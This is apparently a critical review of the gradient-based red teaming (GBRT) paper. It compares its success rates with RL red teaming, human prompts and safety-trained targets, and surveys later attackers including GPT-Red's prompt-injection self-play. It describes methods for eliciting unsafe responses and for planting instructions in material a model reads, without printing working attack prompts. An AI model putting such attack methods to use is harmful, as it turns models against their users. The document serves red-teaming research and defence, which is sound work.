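A low self-BLEU is also weak evidence of variety, especially for garbled text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested 12 diversity measures on sets of short sentences. Measures based on word overlap worked well for sensible sentences but gave high diversity scores to nonsense and to randomly shuffled words. Most GBRT prompts are closer to nonsense or shuffled words than to sensible sentences. Tevet and Berant (2020) also found, in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, that such measures are poor at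 detecting variety of content.

ResponseOnly has the lowest self-BLEU of the automated methods, yet its sample prompts repeatedly mention Islam, Nazism and a few political names. RealismLoss has a self-BLEU of 0.08, but one prompt appears three times in a sample of ten. That sample probably overstates the repetition, because a success rate of 0.86 allows at most about 28 repeats among the 200 prompts.

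Comparing prompts by meaning is a better way to measure their diversity than comparing wording alone, but it is still imperfect. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compare both wording and sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They point out that a few very different prompts can count as diverse while missing most of the prompts that work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) adds that prompts with distant embeddings may still share a style of attack or target the same kind of harm.

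Sorting attacks into categories measures their variety more directly. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to assign each attack to one of 35 tactics, then measures how evenly the attacks are spread across them. The GBRT paper doesn't categorize its prompts this way, and its self-BLEU scores measure how much the wording varies, but not how many faults the prompts expose.

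In the GBRT paper's experiments, changing the training settings could expose a different fault. With one group of settings, about half of plain GBRT's prompts contained the typographic antisemitic slur that the evaluation classifier misses, but with another group none did. Two hundred runs with the same settings may therefore fail to expose faults that a few runs with different settings would reveal.

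### Language, instruction and length

Although LaMDA's training data was mostly English, many of the prompts were in German. The share was 18% for plain GBRT, 50% for RealismLoss before any filtering, and 100% for Finetune. For ResponseOnly, only 21% of the prompts but 66% of the responses were German. An automatic language detector produced these figures, and a prompt of six jumbled tokens gives it little evidence.

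Wichers and colleagues suspect that the safety classifier performs worse in German and wrongly rates some harmless German responses as unsafe, which would draw the search towards German. The Finetune results give this some support. The variant's response-only success rate was 0.24 on the original responses and 0.19 after translation into English, so about a fifth of its successes depended on the language.

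Removing German tokens from the vocabulary raised RealismLoss's response-only rate from 0.44 to 0.62 but lowered ResponseOnly's from 0.57 to 0.40. Both changes are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. German tokens seem to have led RealismLoss to poorer prompts, but they helped ResponseOnly find some that worked even after translation. The paper's main results use whichever vocabulary worked better for each method, so they report RealismLoss's 0.62 without German tokens and ResponseOnly's 0.57 with them.

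Finetune depends even more on its instruction. When Wichers and colleagues replaced the question about unsafe answers with "Hi", its response-only rate fell from 0.19 to 0.01. The rate for RL red teaming, which uses the same instruction, fell from 0.12 to zero. Much of the success of both methods therefore comes from what the pretrained model already produces when asked for such prompts. A better instruction might raise their rates, but Wichers and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

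The last test varied the number of tokens in ResponseOnly's prompts and in the responses it trained on, with settings tuned separately for each combination:

| Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Response-only rate | Prompt-and-response rate | Perspective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

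Wichers and colleagues conclude that longer prompts and responses work better. The longest combination did best on every measure, but the shortest equalled or beat the 6-token prompts and 4-token responses used in the main experiments. Prompt and response length mostly changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

The earlier disagreement between Perspective and the evaluation classifier, where Perspective's rate was only 0.21, is specific to the main experiments' lengths and settings. At the other three lengths in the table, Perspective's rate is within 0.02 of the response-only rate. Perhaps the separate tuning led each search to a different kind of unsafe response, and Perspective recognises some kinds more easily than others.

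## Results against reinforcement learning, human prompts and safer models

Wichers and colleagues claim in their abstract that GBRT is better than a strong RL red teaming method at finding prompts that trigger unsafe responses. Their results clearly support this for RealismLoss and ResponseOnly, but not for plain GBRT or Finetune. The table gives each method's success rate against the original LaMDA target, with its standard error.

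| Method | Response-only | Prompt-and-response | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GBRT | 0.12 ± 0.023 | 0.33 ± 0.033 | 0.14 ± 0.024 |
| RealismLoss | 0.62 ± 0.034 | 0.86 ± 0.025 | 0.61 ± 0.034 |
| ResponseOnly | 0.57 ± 0.035 | 0.42 ± 0.035 | 0.21 ± 0.029 |
| Finetune | 0.19 ± 0.028 | 0.20 ± 0.028 | 0.17 ± 0.027 |
| RL red teaming | 0.12 ± 0.023 | 0.11 ± 0.022 | 0.12 ± 0.023 |
| BAD (human prompts) | 0.04 ± 0.014 | 0.03 ± 0.012 | 0.08 ± 0.019 |

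If two methods have standard errors a and b, their combined standard error is √(a² + b²), and a gap of more than about two combined standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. RealismLoss leads RL red teaming by about 12 combined standard errors or more on every measure. ResponseOnly leads it by more than 7 on both LaMDA scores, but by only 2.4 on Perspective.

Plain GBRT ties with RL red teaming when the classifier sees only the response, and the two differ by less than one standard error on Perspective. Plain GBRT leads clearly only on the prompt-and-response score, which its toxic prompts can inflate. Finetune leads RL by 1.9 standard errors on the response-only score, 2.5 on the prompt-and-response score and 1.4 on Perspective, so only its prompt-and-response lead is clear. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that plain GBRT and RL red teaming were the worst methods, but say every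 other version of GBRT found significantly more successful prompts than RL.

These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty for Finetune and RL red teaming. For each method, all 200 prompts came from one trained model, so the errors don't include the variation between training runs, which can be large. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of RL attacker three times against the same small Qwen model. The Qwen model blocked 34% of the attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which implies that one of the three attackers mostly failed.

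### Repetition in the baseline

RL red teaming's low success rate seems to come mainly from repetition. Wichers and colleagues list ten randomly chosen prompts from their RL model. All ten are short, coherent requests for an offensive or unsafe word, and seven drew responses with an unsafe score above 0.9. This sample would be very unlikely if only 11% of the model's prompts had worked. The success rate excludes repeats, so it leaves out most of the RL model's successful prompts.

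Discounting repeats is reasonable, but the rule only catches exact copies, which favours GBRT. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10²⁷ strings, but only a limited number of them ask for an offensive word. Two GBRT runs can exploit the same fault with different strings and be counted as two successes.

Perez and colleagues handled repeats differently. They sampled until they had the required number of unique questions, then measured the share that drew an offensive reply, so repeats added sampling time but did not lower the rate.

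Wichers and colleagues checked whether a larger RL sample would help by doubling it from 200 to 400 prompts, but the number of unique successes rose only from 22 to 24. This is good evidence that their trained model could produce few other successful prompts. It doesn't show that RL red teaming could find no more, because they drew the extra prompts from the same model instead of training another. They trained only one RL model, while the GBRT methods that learn a table got 200 fresh starts. Several RL models, trained with different seeds and instructions, might together have found many more distinct prompts.

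### Tuning, cost and the human prompts

Wichers and colleagues tried five training temperatures, two evaluation temperatures and four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model in their reimplementation of the RL baseline. That makes at most 40 settings, compared with 500 to 1,000 tuning trials for each GBRT method.

The gap in computing time is smaller than the gap in those counts. An RL run took about 2 hours. If changing the evaluation temperature required no retraining, RL would need 20 runs, or about 40 hours. At 3 to 5 minutes per trial, tuning a table-learning GBRT method would take 25 to 83 hours. Still, a search of 40 settings is much less thorough than one of 500, and a method's inventors are usually better at tuning it than at tuning a competing method.

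The reimplementation may also differ from the original in important ways. Before starting reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned their prompt writer on questions that had drawn offensive replies, a step the GBRT paper doesn't mention. The paper also limits the RL prompts to the same length as GBRT's, which is short for an ordinary question, and doesn't test RL at the longer lengths where ResponseOnly did best.

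The running times don't show which method needs less compute. The RL runs used a 4×4 block of TPUs (16 of Google's machine learning chips), while the table-learning GBRT runs used a 2×2×2 block (8 chips), and the paper does not give the chips' generation. Ignoring the hardware and the tuning, the hourly yields are similar. One RL run produced about 24 unique successes in 2 hours by the response-only score, and RealismLoss produced about 124 in 10 to 17 hours. However, RealismLoss can probably continue at about that rate, whereas the RL model had nearly stopped producing anything new.

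BAD did worst on all three measures, but this is weak evidence about human red teamers because its opening turns represent their work poorly. GBRT also had the advantage of fitting its prompts to the target model. On Perspective, the gap between BAD and RL red teaming is small enough to be due to chance.

Perez and colleagues had found human prompts more competitive when they compared their methods with 2,598 opening questions from BAD. RL red teaming with the strongest of three penalties produced questions about as effective and varied as the human ones. The human questions were themselves offensive more often (36%, compared with at most 19% for the RL methods), so Perez and colleagues concluded that people and trained models find different faults.

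### A target trained to be safer

Wichers and colleagues also attacked a version of LaMDA that had undergone safety training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

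Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering L makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The preferred responses were the ones human raters judged safer.

The success rates against this safer target were:

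| Method | Response-only | Prompt-and-response | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GBRT | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ResponseOnly | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| RL red teaming | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BAD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Of the GBRT versions tested on the safer model, only plain GBRT succeeded, though the abstract describes this as a success for GBRT in general. Plain GBRT had only tied with RL red teaming on the original target. ResponseOnly fell from 0.57 to 0.03 on the response-only score. Wichers and colleagues left out RealismLoss and Finetune for simplicity, so it is unknown how the most successful version would have done.

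Plain GBRT's response-only rate also rose, strangely, from 0.12 on the original model to 0.20 on the safer one. This is probably because of the typographic antisemitic slur that Wichers and colleagues count as unsafe by a special rule. All ten sample prompts for this test contain the slur's punctuation. Only two of the ten responses score above 0.9, and in both the model replies that it doesn't understand what the user means while repeating a word from the prompt inside that punctuation.

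A model that echoes a slur has a fault worth fixing, but the fault is narrow and much milder than producing hate speech on its own. The paper doesn't give the success rate without the special rule, and if these samples are typical, few successes would remain. It also doesn't say whether the rule applies to the Perspective results. If it does, the same responses would count as successes in every column, which would explain why the three rates are so similar, and Perspective would not be an independent check.

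RL red teaming's near-zero rate is again due to repetition. Nine of its ten sample prompts introduce a quotation from the same comedian, and the model supplies the same morbid line each time. The unsafe scores are 0.90 or 0.91, right at the threshold. Under the uniqueness rule, these count as two or three prompts at most. This seems fair here, because the RL model had found a single trick and the response is hardly dangerous.

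### Training on the prompts GBRT finds

Wichers and colleagues also tested whether GBRT's prompts can help make a model safer. They collected 224 prompts from plain GBRT and ResponseOnly that drew the most unsafe responses, and used DPO to make such responses less likely. When they ran both methods again on the resulting model, plain GBRT's prompt-and-response rate fell from 0.33 to 0.02, and ResponseOnly's fell from 0.42 to 0.11. The response-only rates fell from 0.12 to 0.02 and from 0.57 to 0.10 for the two methods respectively.

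The searches started afresh on the repaired model, so the repair did more than teach it to recognise 224 particular strings. The paper does not report whether the search settings were tuned again for the new model. It also does not report how well the repaired model answers ordinary prompts, which matters because a model that gave the same bland reply to everything would also pass.

More importantly, Wichers and colleagues did not try any other attack on the repaired model. Their test shows that training on GBRT's prompts protects against GBRT, but not against RL or human red teaming.

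Yun and colleagues ran the kind of test that would answer this. They collected 1,024 prompts with each of several methods, trained a separate copy of a model to refuse each method's prompts, and tried every method's prompts on every copy. The table gives the share of attacks blocked, averaged over four small open models. GFlowNet is the form of reinforcement learning that Lee and colleagues used to find varied prompts. Active Attacks builds on it by periodically training the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarting the attacker, which then has to look for different faults.

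| Prompts used for the repair | REINFORCE attacks blocked | GFlowNet attacks blocked | Active Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| REINFORCE | 99.98% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Models repaired with REINFORCE's prompts blocked almost every REINFORCE attack but let through more than half of those from Active Attacks. If Yun and colleagues had tested the repaired models only against the method used for the repair, as the GBRT paper did, the REINFORCE repair would have looked nearly perfect. GBRT's repair might generalise better or worse than this, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

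The GBRT test is stricter in one respect, because it used new prompts found by searching on the repaired model, while Yun and colleagues reused prompts written for unrepaired models. Their results also depend on a single classifier, Llama Guard 2, which was used both to train the attackers and to score their attacks. One attack they list as successful is a question about the treatment for tetanus, which the model answered sensibly. They did check for side effects, though, and a model repaired with Active Attacks kept roughly its original scores on six general benchmarks.

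### Reinforcement learning since GBRT

The RL baseline in the GBRT paper dates from 2022, and later RL methods have mostly tried to make the prompts less repetitive. Hong and colleagues, working at about the same time as GBRT, argue that ordinary RL gives the prompt writer no incentive to look for new prompts once it has found a few that work. They add a novelty reward, which falls as a prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones in wording or meaning, and a bonus for randomness in the prompt writer's choices.

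Against GPT-2, this curiosity-driven method was as effective as ordinary RL and produced more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were both more varied and more effective. It then found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give responses classified as toxic, though the model had given no toxic responses on an earlier published test. That number is probably inflated, because in the four examples printed in the paper, the model makes odd claims, such as that college football does not exist, but says nothing most people would call toxic.

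Novelty rewards don't always work, either. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (*Stable-GFlowNet*, 2026) sampled 1,024 attacks from each of several methods and grouped the successful ones by meaning. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, succeeded 92% of the time but produced 3 distinct attacks on average. Adding curiosity rewards raised that to 4 and cut the success rate to 37%. Their own method, a more stable form of GFlowNet training, produced 134 distinct attacks and succeeded 93% of the time. Attackers that learn from a score alone therefore don't have to be repetitive, and GBRT's advantage over the 2022 baseline may not hold against newer methods. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues compared their methods with GBRT.

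By 2026 RL red teaming had also grown much larger in scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker learned by self-play, earning rewards for making other models misbehave while those models trained to resist it. It mainly practised prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user.

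GPT-Red doesn't need the target's gradients because it sends the target a limited number of trial attacks and revises its text based on the results. It often also gets the target's token probabilities, which provide more information than a single score but much less than a gradient. In early experiments with one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much like the RL baseline in the GBRT paper. Training against many defenders encouraged it to search for each one's weaknesses.

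In scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red teamers or an untrained attacker based on GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which was much harder to attack than earlier models. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try. They also trained GPT-Red less on getting models to produce forbidden content, which is closer to GBRT's task, so its results do not show that it would beat GBRT there.

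They regard methods that optimise a prompt token by token as "distinct and complementary" to their own, but note that such methods often need white-box access and many queries, and that the resulting prompts transfer poorly to new models. Wichers and colleagues similarly suggest using both GBRT and RL red teaming to cover more of a model's faults, because the two methods produced such different prompts in their experiments.
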